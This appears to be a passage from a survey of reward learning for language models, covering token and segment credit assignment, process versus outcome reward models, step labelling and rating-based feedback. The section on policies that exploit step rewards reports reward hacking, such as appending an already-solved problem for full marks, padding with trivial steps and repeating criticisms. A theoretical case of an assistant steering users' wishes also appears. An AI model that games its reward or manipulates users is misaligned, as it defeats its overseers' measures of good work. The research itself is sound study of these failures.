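A reward model can learn more from many labels together than from one. Suppose people also see answers with the same first, second and fourth sentences but a correct third one, and prefer them. Only the third sentence can explain that choice. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model had become sensitive to such details. They asked contractors to improve summaries with very small edits. The larger reward model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84% of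 the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time.

Labels on whole answers can't separate qualities that always occur together, though. If detailed answers contain both more facts and more mistakes, and people like the detail, the reward model may learn to favour the mistakes too. Length caused this kind of problem in the summaries. When an improvement made a summary shorter, people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 63% of the time. Mistakes that annotators never notice don't affect the labels.

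Several researchers have tried to infer which parts of an answer contributed to its score without asking people for more detailed labels. As with clips, many ways of dividing the score among the parts add up to the same total, so every method needs an extra assumption.

### Token scores from direct preference optimisation

The inventors of direct preference optimisation (DPO) derived it by treating the whole answer as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that it also gives each token a reward:

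token reward = β × log(π(token | text so far) / π_ref(token | text so far))

Here π is the trained model and π_ref is a reference model, usually the same model before this training. With β at 0.1, a token whose probability falls from 0.2 to 0.02 gets −0.23, and one whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3 gets 0.04. The sum over all the tokens is the score that DPO fits to people's choices.

The method's inputs are people's choices and the reference model. It assumes that people choose according to the sum of hidden token rewards, and that training finds the best policy for those rewards. If both assumptions hold, each token's score is its advantage, which includes the token's effect on the expected reward from the rest of the answer.

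The same paper's mathematics implies that the choices don't determine the hidden rewards. For example, adding 3 points to the second sentence about the seasons and subtracting 3 from the third leaves the total unchanged. If every answer that passes through that point gets the same adjustment, the predicted choices and the best policy stay the same. Skalse and colleagues discuss this as potential shaping. DPO's formula selects one of the possible splits of the total, but the annotator never expressed a view on the third sentence.

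Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the token scores with a summary of a post about a job offer. They changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the "entry level" position to a "management" one. The scores flagged both errors and changed little elsewhere. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and they call for a larger study.

In one experiment, the trained model used its probabilities to search for better summaries. It developed five candidates at once and kept the most likely one, which raised its win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%, with GPT-4 as the judge. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. The gain suggests that the probabilities contain a useful reward, but the experiment didn't test whether the token scores identify the right words.

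### Rewards for short segments

A token such as "Brit" or "cod" means little on its own, and its contribution depends on what comes next. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives rewards to short segments. A new segment starts wherever a language model's prediction of the next token is uncertain. After "Four Noble", for example, "Truths" is easy to predict, so it should stay in the same segment.

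The labels are still choices between whole answers. To connect them to segments, Yin and colleagues assume that an answer is as good as its average segment:

answer score = (reward of segment 1 + … + reward of segment T) / T

They fit this score to the choices with Bradley-Terry. They chose the average after looking at examples in their data, and say that other datasets may need a different rule. Averaging and summing can rank the same answers differently. If an answer has three segments worth 1 point each, adding a fourth worth 0.6 lowers the average from 1 to 0.9 but raises the sum from 3 to 3.6.

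The policy then learns to maximise the sum of the segment rewards, even though the reward model learned from averages. Before this step, Yin and colleagues adjust each reward for the usual mean and spread at that position in an answer, and divide it equally among the segment's tokens. Without any adjustment for mean and spread, the win rate on one test fell from 31% to 20%.

The next table compares policies trained with rewards for pieces of different sizes. Each cell gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, then the win rate on Arena-Hard. In both tests, an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model.

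| Reward given to | Phi3-mini | Phi3.1-mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 27.1% / 31.3% | 19.4% / 19.5% | 21.2% / 18.7% |
| Sentence | 25.6% / 32.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Segment | 31.1% / 34.0% | 26.2% / 28.5% | 25.1% / 30.4% |
| Token | 27.8% / 27.2% | 22.5% / 23.2% | 23.8% / 26.0% |

Segments did best every time. Tokens beat whole answers on two of the models but did much worse than whole answers on Arena-Hard with Phi3-mini, so smaller pieces aren't always better. The "sentences" were often only parts of sentences, because the program also split the text at commas and colons.

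Yin and colleagues checked the segment rewards themselves only by looking at examples. In one repetitive answer about earthquakes, the repeated sentences got low segment rewards, while a token-level model still gave high rewards to some of the repeated words.

They also tried scoring segments with an ordinary reward model trained only on whole answers. The resulting policy won 14% of the AlpacaEval comparisons, down from 19% before any of this training, evidently because an ordinary reward model is bad at scoring unfinished text.

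### Scoring unfinished answers

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) measured this weakness by showing reward models only the first half of two answers and testing whether they could predict which complete answer was preferred. An ordinary reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B was right 51% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 93% when it saw the complete answers. The usual loss uses only the score at the last token, so the model isn't trained to give meaningful scores earlier in the answer.

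Nikulkov trains the reward model on the same whole-answer choices but adds a requirement. The score of an unfinished answer should equal the average final score of all the answers that begin that way:

score(first k tokens) = E[final score | first k tokens]

Two penalties push the model towards this. One grows with the gap between each intermediate score and the final score, and the other with the jumps between neighbouring tokens. A token's credit is then the change it causes:

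credit of token k = score(first k tokens) − score(first k − 1 tokens)

Suppose the scores after the four sentences about the seasons are 0.5, 1.2, 0.3 and 0.6. Then the sentences' credits are 0.5, 0.7, −0.9 and 0.3, which add up to the final score of 0.6. The false sentence can therefore lose points even in an answer that people preferred.

With this training, the Llama model's accuracy on half-finished answers rose from 51% to 85%. The largest model in the test, Qwen3 32B, improved from 60% to 89%. Accuracy on complete answers hardly changed for either model. In one example, a model listed the Fibonacci numbers but wrote 10 instead of 8, and the score dropped sharply at the wrong number.

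Nikulkov points out that these scores predict how an answer will turn out rather than measure how good the text is so far. If answers with a very confident opening usually go wrong later, the opening loses points before any mistake appears. The right credits also depend on how the policy tends to continue an answer, so they change as it learns. Further tests showed that the scores matched the required averages only approximately.

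PPO needs a reward model and a value function. One temporally coherent model could serve as both, which reduced peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. But the answers didn't improve. An AI judge preferred answers from a version of the new method and answers from standard training 34% of the time each.

### Dividing a finished score between sentences

*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts with an ordinary reward model's score for a complete answer and does not require retraining the model. The researchers argue that people judge sentences and claims rather than tokens, and that splitting the score very finely amplifies the reward model's noise, so their method first divides the score between sentences.

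1. The computer deletes one word from a sentence, in up to three different ways, and scores the whole answer again each time.
2. From the changes in the score and in a numerical representation of the sentence's meaning, it estimates how the sentence influences the score.
3. It divides the score with a rule adapted from bargaining theory, meant to stop important sentences from getting too little. Sentence i gets uᵢ / (u₁ + … + u_K) × the answer's score, where uᵢ measures how well its influence fits with the combined influence of all K sentences.
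4. A small network divides each sentence's reward among its tokens, using positive weights that add up to 1.

In practice, PPO uses the resulting shares to adjust the advantage of the whole answer:

token advantage = answer advantage × [(1 − λ) + λ × clip(token's share / average share)]

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the shares matter, and "clip" limits extreme values.

The shares are always positive, so even a false sentence gets some reward. If the answer about the seasons scores 2 points, its sentences might get 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, where 0.3 is the false sentence's share. When an answer does better than expected, training encourages all its sentences to some degree. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that dividing a score can't correct a mistake in the reward model, and that sentences may be the wrong unit for mathematical proofs or code.

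They trained the language model Gemma-2-9B and used GPT-4o-mini to judge its answers. The judge preferred the new method's answers in 53% of comparisons and those from standard training in 36.5%, with ties in the rest. The full method also beat a version that stopped at sentences, by 55% to 35%, and one that refined only the tokens, by 49% to 42%.

Chen and colleagues also report steadier training. During the first thousand steps, the quantity that PPO optimises changed by an average of 0.001 between checks, compared with 0.011 in standard training. But this is weak evidence, because the variation around these averages was larger than the averages.

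### Comparing the scores with human judgement

The same annotator choice can lead to different scores for the false sentence because the methods make different assumptions. DPO and temporally coherent reward models can penalise the sentence within a winning answer, while S2T-RLHF can only reward it less.

Better answers after training don't show that a split matches people's reasons, because more frequent feedback may help the policy even when some of it is assigned to the wrong words. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) had seven people pick the best of four answers to each of 120 prompts. A new method of assigning credit to tokens won on 65% of the prompts, and GRPO, a common algorithm that gives each answer a single reward, won on 17%. The judges saw only the answers, so their choices didn't test whether the token scores were right.

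Nikulkov reports a more direct test on ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions in which human experts marked the first wrong step. The scores below, out of 100, are high only if a model both finds the errors and accepts the correct solutions.

| Labels used in training | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between whole answers | Temporally coherent, Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 |
| Whether the final answer was correct | Temporally coherent, Llama 3.1 8B | 44.9 |
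| Whether the final answer was correct | DPO-style token scores, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.2 |
| Labels on individual steps | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 |

The model that learned from preferences was by far the worst of these at finding the mistakes that experts had marked. This is probably partly because its training data, unlike the data for the other three, weren't specialised in mathematics. Two other models trained on step labels scored below 30, so step labels don't guarantee a good result either. Still, the test gives little reason to trust token scores derived from general preferences to show where an answer goes wrong.

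Mathematical steps are right or wrong, but people may dislike a passage for its tone or because it wanders off the subject. Researchers could test token scores on ordinary answers by comparing the scores with passages that people have marked. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators highlight what they like and dislike in each of two answers, and give their reasons, before choosing between them.

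## Labels on reasoning steps and passages of text

An annotator who can mark parts of an answer can point to the false sentence about the seasons, so nobody has to infer the error from a judgment of the whole answer. Researchers have collected such labels for passages of ordinary text and for steps in mathematical solutions. A passage can be bad in several ways at once. Solution steps are usually either right or wrong, but each depends on the steps before it.

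### Marking errors in passages

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had a small language model answer factual questions from supplied documents. For each question, a worker read one answer and highlighted its errors. The researchers then trained a separate reward model for each type of error.

| Type of error | Piece that gets a reward | Reward | Weight |
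|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | +1 if clean, −1 if not | 0.3 |
| False or unverifiable fact | Sentence | +1 if clean, −1 if not | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | A score fitted to pairwise comparisons | 0.3 |

The researchers chose how much text each label would cover after two workers had marked the same 300 answers. The workers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed fairly well on which sentence contained a false fact and which part of a sentence was irrelevant. Missing information has no location in the text, so the label for it covers the whole answer.

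During training, the policy receives each reward at the last token of the piece it concerns:

reward at token t = sum of (weight × score) for every piece that ends at t − β × log(π(token | text so far) / π_start(token | text so far))

The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. For example, if the policy writes "Earth is also closest to the sun in June, which adds to the heat," and the relevance model accepts both halves but the factual model rejects the sentence, the policy gets 0.3 at the comma and 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 at the full stop, before the penalty. If the factual model had accepted the sentence, the policy would have got 0.8 at the full stop.

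For comparison, the same workers also chose between whole answers, and Wu and colleagues trained another policy on those choices. On 200 test questions, people found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text in the answers of the policy trained on marked errors than in the other policy's answers. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases, less complete in 9.5%, and tied in the rest. Training on whole-answer choices also reduced factual errors, but it increased irrelevance and repetition.

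When people judged overall quality, the lead was only 61 answers to 49, with 90 ties, which could easily be luck. The rival policy's reward model was also poor, predicting people's choices between whole answers only 57% of the time. More comparisons might have narrowed the gap.

Workers took about six minutes per question, whether they marked the errors in one answer or compared four answers in all six possible pairs. Marking errors therefore costs no more than comparing all six pairs, but a developer who needs only one comparison per question would presumably pay less.

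Another experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that finer rewards can help even without finer labels. They trained two GPT-2 policies using scores from the same existing toxicity detector. One policy got a single score at the end of its text, and the other got a reward after each sentence for how much that sentence had lowered or raised the toxicity. The sentence rewards add up to the single score plus a constant, so both policies were trained to maximize the same total. The toxicity of the worst of four continuations, averaged over prompts, was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with a single score and 0.081 with a reward for each sentence.

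### The first tests on reasoning steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first thorough comparison of process labels and outcome labels for language models. Labellers saw a school-level word problem, a correct solution and a model's solution, and marked the model's first major mistake, meaning a step that was wrong or that had to be undone to reach the right answer. The researchers counted every step before the mistake as correct and every step from the mistake onwards as incorrect. They obtained 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

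They used these labels to train a *process reward model*, which predicts after each step whether the solution is correct so far. They also trained an *outcome reward model*, which predicts whether the final answer will be right. The table shows the results when each model helped to choose among 96 solutions per problem. The last column counts only solutions with a right final answer. One such solution, to a problem about a man who uses six face masks a day, included the statement that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the correct total of 12.

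| How the solution was chosen | Wrong final answer | Right answer with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no reward model | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Each reward model helped a lot, and the difference between them was small. Training the policy further on their scores also gave similar results, with 12.7% wrong answers for outcome labels and 12.9% for process labels.

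This seems to be because the outcome reward model had learned to check steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may apply only to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

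Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) found a clear advantage for process labels. Labellers judged GPT-4's solutions to harder problems, taken from the MATH dataset. They marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They stopped at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

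The process reward model in "Let's Verify Step by Step" gives each step a probability of being correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 0.95 each score 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the product favours short solutions. Using the minimum would give 0.95 for any number of such steps. The choice made little difference in practice. When the model picked from 1,860 solutions per problem, its pick was correct for 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

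The process reward model picked a correct answer for 72.9% of 234 problems from recent American school exams and mathematics contests, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. Each method had 100 solutions per problem to choose from.

These two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They used their large process reward model as the labeller and trained small reward models on identical solutions, with either step labels or one verdict per solution. The models trained on step labels performed better at every dataset size. They did so even when the labeller rejected solutions that had reached the right answer by bad reasoning, so the advantage doesn't come only from catching such solutions.

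The amount of labelling probably explains most of the disagreement between the two studies. Lightman and colleagues had about 80 times as many step labels, and in their controlled test, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, which is what Uesato and colleagues had found. Lightman and colleagues also used harder problems. When nearly every solution contains a mistake, marking another one as wrong gives a reward model little information, but marking where it went wrong still helps. However, they used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions and didn't train a policy on its scores, which would have been a much harder test.

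### Replacing the labellers

Few developers can afford 800,000 human labels, so most later work generates labels automatically. In a popular method, a language model finishes the solution several times from each step, much as Fürnkranz and colleagues let a policy finish a robot's run. If five of eight continuations reach the right answer, the step gets a label of 5/8, or simply "correct" because at least one succeeded. The method needs only the right final answer, but it measures how often the model succeeds from a step rather than whether the step is correct. A wrong step may get a high score because a capable model recovers from it, and a right step may get a low score because a weak model fails later.

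*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from sampled continuations with labels from humans and from a language model told to judge each step. The reward models trained on each were tested on ProcessBench, the collection of solutions with expert-marked errors. Human labels gave the best score, 56.5 out of 100, although they were the smallest dataset. The language model's labels gave 46.5, and sampled continuations gave 40.1.

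The order reversed when the reward models had to pick the best of eight solutions. Models trained on labels from continuations picked a right answer 65.9% of the time and those trained on human labels 64.9%, both slightly below a majority vote. This test counts only final answers, so it doesn't penalise a reward model for accepting bad reasoning. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend testing on steps as well. They also cleaned up the labels by keeping a solution only if the continuations and the judge put the first error in the same place. Training on the remaining 40% or so of the data worked about as well as training on all of it with the judge's labels.

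The labels can also come from the final answer alone. The simplest method gives every step the same label as the answer, which *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes as needing less computation than continuations but being less accurate. In *FreePRM*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduce the effect of wrong step labels by letting the reward model divide its probability between "right", "wrong" and "unsure". For a solution with a right answer, the probabilities of "right" and "unsure" should add up to nearly 1, so the model can put probability on "unsure" when a step looks doubtful.

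In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) train a language model to write out its checks, label each step and then give a verdict on the final answer. The model earns a reward only when the verdict is right, and nobody scores its step labels. Because careful checking leads to better verdicts, training also strengthens the checking.

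The table gives ProcessBench scores for these methods. *SCAN* (2025) removes noise from continuation labels. Rows with the same base model are roughly comparable.

| Source of the labels | Base model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.5 |
| Final answer copied to every step, with "unsure" | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.0 |
| Model judge | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.5 |
| Sampled continuations | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.1 |
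| Final answers, with written-out checks | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 77.7 |
| No training, model simply asked to judge | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.8 |
| Sampled continuations, cleaned by SCAN | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 61.7 |
| No training, model simply asked to judge | GPT-5.4 | 79.4 |

A version of Fan and colleagues' method built on a reasoning model scored 85.2 after training on 3,200 solutions. Two older methods that also used only final answers, but without written checks, scored below 30 with the same amount of data. So the written checking seems to matter more than the source of the labels. The table has no results for the newer Qwen3 model trained on human labels, so it doesn't show that human labels are worse than automatic ones.

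Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, train a reward model without step labels or final answers. They write a plus sign after each step up to some point, then a minus sign to mark the first error, and measure the probability a language model assigns to those signs. The reward model learns to pick the most plausible place for the minus sign. It located first errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same language model did when used as an ordinary judge.

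These results come from mathematics, where a wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong. This happens less often in tasks where an AI agent uses tools or searches the web. On those tasks, training by Fan and colleagues' method raised the reasoning model's accuracy at finding the first error only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

### How far people and models agree

A score against expert labels means less if experts disagree with each other. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had six annotators check solutions to very hard physics questions. Two annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on exactly where the first error was. The locations they chose were within one step of each other 64% of the time.

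In the main part of the study, the researchers compared physicists' labels with labels from a debate between two AI models. For 79% of solutions, the two sets agreed on whether there was an error. Where both sets marked a wrong step, it was the same one 51% of the time. The models seem to agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, although the comparison between people used different solutions. Other work also suggests that detecting an error is easier than locating it. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026), a person checked 180 solutions in which GPT-5.6 had reported a wrong step, and all of them contained one.

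Yeadon and colleagues also found that a model's judgement of the steps depends heavily on what it is told about the answer. When the researchers gave eight AI judges the right final answer, the share of wrong-answer solutions the judges caught rose by 30 percentage points, but they got no better at finding mistakes in solutions that ended in a right answer. When the researchers instead presented a solution's own wrong answer as correct, the share of faulty solutions flagged by seven of the judges fell by 66 points. A developer who shows a model judge the final answer may therefore get step labels that are in effect outcome labels. Lightman and colleagues showed their human labellers the final answers too, and people may be influenced in the same way.

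### What counts as a step, and as a good one

Uesato and colleagues treated each line as a step, as did Lightman and colleagues, who first trained GPT-4 to write one step per line. Zhang and colleagues split solutions at blank lines. Such rules are easy to automate, but a line may contain half a calculation or three separate claims. *StepWiser* (2025) divides reasoning into coherent chunks instead. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adjusts the size of a step to the model's confidence.

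Modern reasoning models also try ideas and abandon them. When Yeadon and colleagues' annotators discussed their labels, they disagreed most about these abandoned attempts. The researchers decided that trying an approach, finding it inadequate and dropping it is not an error, but that a false statement made along the way is.

A step can be correct without helping to solve the problem. Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *SPRM*, point out that a successful solution can contain a decisive move, a harmless restatement and an irrelevant detour. They estimate how much each step contributed to the result, using a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. The neutral label in PRM800K served a similar purpose, but Lightman and colleagues ended up treating neutral steps as correct.

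The usefulness of a reasoning step is hard to judge. *PRO-Step* (2026) concerns a policy that looks things up before it answers. A stronger model checked the step labels, and agreement was measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.82 for answers but 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the question was whether a thought added useful information.

### After the first error

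Suppose a solution says that 3 boxes of 12 pencils make 34 pencils, and then that half of 34 is 17. The second step is correct arithmetic on a wrong number. Uesato and colleagues' rule labels it incorrect, and in PRM800K it gets no label because labelling stops at the first error. Zhang and colleagues deleted such steps because they thought the extra labels might confuse the reward model. Gadetsky and colleagues also predict only the position of the first error, because it is unclear what "correct" means after that.

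Stopping at the first mistake saves labelling time. It also makes comparisons with outcome labels fairer, because step labels add no information when a solution is correct and add only the location of the first mistake when it is wrong. However, the reward model does not learn to distinguish correct steps from new mistakes later in a faulty solution.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of logic puzzles, has a separate label for a step that inherits an earlier mistake. Its three annotators agreed about 91% of the time, so people can evidently apply this sort of distinction. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) trains the reward model to rank steps rather than classify each as right or wrong.

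### The cost of experts

Labelling advanced work takes specialists, unlike labelling school arithmetic, which mainly takes patience. Yeadon and colleagues could get physicists to label only 174 of their 237 solutions. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test of scientific and logical reasoning, three people had to find and explain the first error in each solution, then read one another's explanations when they disagreed. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) asks experts to read entire proofs and record every problem up to the first fatal one.

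Choosing carefully which solutions people label can save money. Lightman and colleagues preferred solutions with a wrong answer but a high score from their current reward model, since that model must be mistaken about at least one step. In their small-scale test, this made each label about 2.6 times as useful. Zheng and colleagues describe a system that requests human labels only when automatic signals are uncertain.

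Formal proof checkers are another source of step labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that verifies mathematics written in a strict formal language, and uses them to train a reward model that reads ordinary written proofs. This avoids both the cost of hiring experts and the bias of model judges, but a proof checker can't identify poor taste or bad advice.

### Policies that exploit step rewards

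A reward after every step gives a policy more chances to find a mistake in the reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may learn to write steps that merely sound correct. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) notes that researchers have studied such weaknesses much less in process reward models than in outcome reward models.

*ScalePRM* (2025) describes several ways the policy exploited its reward during training. When the researchers set no rules for the format of an answer, the policy followed a failed solution with a different problem that was already solved, and the reward model gave the whole text full marks. In another case, the policy padded its solutions with extra steps because 40% of the reward came from the average step score. If three of five steps are correct, the average is 0.6, and adding five trivially true steps raises it to 0.8. Under a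 different scheme, with no penalty tied to the number of steps, solutions shrank to a single step.

The reward formula often makes such behaviour predictable. In a common formula given in the textbook, each step earns the logarithm of its probability of being correct. The sum over a solution is the logarithm of Lightman and colleagues' product. No step can earn more than zero, so a policy loses less by writing fewer steps. Ten steps that each have a 0.95 probability of being correct earn a total of about −0.51, while one such step earns about −0.05. Wu and colleagues' factual reward instead favours longer answers, because every sentence that passes earns 0.5. When they removed the relevance reward, the answers became about 75% longer and copied large parts of the source documents.

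Language models trained to criticise answers can exploit their reward in the same way. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the model received a process reward when its criticisms resembled human-written ones. Late in training, it began to repeat identical criticisms, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The researchers then made the program that measured resemblance check for repetition first.

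Better labels don't necessarily prevent this. Gadetsky and colleagues trained policies on a reward model fitted to PRM800K's human labels, and the policies quickly learned to exploit it. Their own reward model, trained without labels, was exploited less often and less badly, though they report that it didn't stop exploitation entirely. Training one small policy with it also gave 4% higher accuracy than training on checked final answers.

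Several remedies limit how much reward a policy can gain from its steps alone. If a solution's reward depends on its worst step, padding the solution can't raise the reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a coding method that rewards good reasoning only if the finished program runs correctly. *VeriGate* (2026) aims to add step scores while keeping the reliability of an answer checker. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with a program that checks each step against a specification, which works only when someone can write the specification.

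### Beside checkable answers in late 2026

In mathematics and programming, most training now uses a program to check the final result, either by comparing the answer with a known one or by running the code, so no reward model is needed. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, credit this approach with large gains in both fields. Even some researchers who want finer rewards no longer ask for step labels. *GRAIL* (2026), for example, uses the model's own gradients to set how much of the final reward each token receives.

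Checking the final answer doesn't show whether the reasoning is correct. In Yeadon and colleagues' study, 24 of the 154 physics solutions with a right answer contained a mistake, and training on the answers would have rewarded all 24 in full. The answer key can also be wrong. The researchers reviewed 99 questions from a well-known test and found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible.

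In 2022, Uesato and colleagues advised using outcome labels when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process labels otherwise. One of their arguments was that an assistant trained to maximise its users' overall satisfaction might learn to steer them towards wishes that are easy to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its own, the assistant gains nothing from changing what they will want later. This argument was theoretical, and they couldn't test it with school arithmetic.

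Proofs, open-ended questions and long jobs done by agents therefore need step labels most, but they are also the hardest to label. Yang and colleagues note that human evaluation gets more expensive as the reasoning gets longer. Much of the 2026 work on mathematics uses people's step labels to test reward models rather than to train them. Fan, Gadetsky, Bao and their colleagues all train without these labels, then use the experts' marks in ProcessBench to test whether their reward models can spot mistakes.

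## Ratings and approvals compared with pairwise choices

Labels on reasoning steps are mostly absolute judgements of right or wrong. Clips and whole answers seldom have a correct version to check against, so a rating or a thumbs up depends on the annotator's own standard. It's fairly easy to turn such labels into a reward function, but harder to tell whether people give them more or less reliably than pairwise choices.

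### Approving and disapproving of single moves

Knox and Stone (2008) designed TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) to let people teach a computer with little effort and without knowing how it learns. A trainer watches the computer act and gives positive or negative signals. The computer learns from these to predict what signal the trainer would give for any action in any state, and it takes the action with the highest predicted signal.

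TAMER relies on the trainer to account for an action's long-run consequences in each signal, so it doesn't add up future rewards as reinforcement learning normally does. This makes the signal more like an advantage than a reward. If the trainer praises a smooth left turn that leads to a dead end, nothing in the method corrects the mistake.

In the experiments in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), people taught a system to play the video game Tetris. They practised for about 10 minutes and then trained it for about 15. A later paper by the same researchers, *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, reports that such training can greatly reduce the experience a system needs to learn a good policy.

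### Turning scores and grades into rewards

The usual method for numeric ratings is regression, which fits the reward model's output to the number the person gave. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings of language model answers from 1 to 7, rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1, and minimised

loss = (sigmoid(score) − rescaled rating)²

If ratings from 1 to 7 are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a rating of 5 becomes 0.67, and the score whose sigmoid equals 0.67 is about 0.69. No finite score fits a 7 exactly, because the sigmoid only approaches 1.

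For clips, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* leaves out the sigmoid and makes the sum of the step rewards match the rating. A rating of 8 for a 50-step clip means an average reward of 0.16 per step. Unlike choices between clips of equal length, ratings therefore determine the constant added to each step's reward. But that constant depends on the scale's numbers. On a scale from 1 to 10, even a terrible clip has a positive total, which may teach a robot to prolong its run. A scale from −5 to 5 would not have this effect.

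The simplest way to learn from a thumbs up or down is classification. The sigmoid of the score is the predicted probability of a thumbs up, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss, as it does for pairwise choices. A score of zero then means a predicted approval rate of 50%.

For grades such as "bad", "okay" and "good", one solution is to set boundaries between them. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, describe such a method by White and colleagues. The computer rescales a clip's predicted return, G, to lie between 0 and 1. Grade i covers the range from Bᵢ to Bᵢ₊₁, and its probability is proportional to

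e^(−k × (G − Bᵢ) × (G − Bᵢ₊₁))

The exponent is positive inside the range and negative outside it, and k sets how sharply the model separates the grades. With three equal ranges, k at 10 and a predicted return of 0.5, the model gives "okay" a probability of 60% and the other two grades 20% each. Training maximizes the probability of the grades people gave.

This pulls every "okay" clip towards 0.5, even if some are clearly better than others, and somebody has to choose the boundaries. Kharyal and colleagues' own method, R4, avoids both problems by using only the order of the grades. The computer draws one clip from each grade, ranks the clips by predicted return, and averages the squared differences between ranks and grades. If three clips have grades 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 0.67. Exact ranks jump when two clips swap places, so the computer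 uses smoothed ranks that change gradually.

Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if the grades contain no errors, the reward functions that minimise this loss are exactly those that rank every higher-graded clip above every lower-graded one. In effect, R4 turns ratings into comparisons. If 100 clips fall evenly into four grades, they give 3,750 ordered pairs, compared with 100 from 100 pairwise choices. However, R4 loses the information about whether a "good" clip is good or only better than the rest.

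On four of six simulated walking, running and standing tasks, R4 ended with a higher reward than all four methods it was compared with, three of which learned from pairwise choices. A rating and a choice counted equally towards the labelling budget, although a choice means watching two clips. However, the ratings came from a program that made no errors, and R4 also used a different schedule for requesting labels and a different way of selecting clips, so the form of the labels may explain only part of its lead.

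### Thumbs up and thumbs down for language models

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train a language model on approvals and disapprovals of single answers. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Like DPO, it needs no separate reward model. It uses two quantities:

r = log(π(answer | prompt) / π_ref(answer | prompt))

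z = the average of r over answers that the current policy would write

With equal weight on both labels, the losses are

thumbs up: 1 − sigmoid(β × (r − z))

thumbs down: 1 − sigmoid(β × (z − r))

Training raises r above z for approved answers and lowers it below z for the others. If a crude change to the policy makes an approved answer more likely but also moves the policy far from the reference model, z rises too and the loss hardly improves. Calculating z properly would require generating many new answers, so the method estimates it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts.

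KTO updates the policy most strongly when r equals z. With β at 0.1, an approved answer whose r is 50 below z produces an update only about 3% as strong, whereas DPO updates most strongly on the pairs the policy gets most wrong. Labels that strongly contradict the policy therefore have little effect in KTO. This limits the damage from mistaken labels, but it also slows correction when the policy is wrong.

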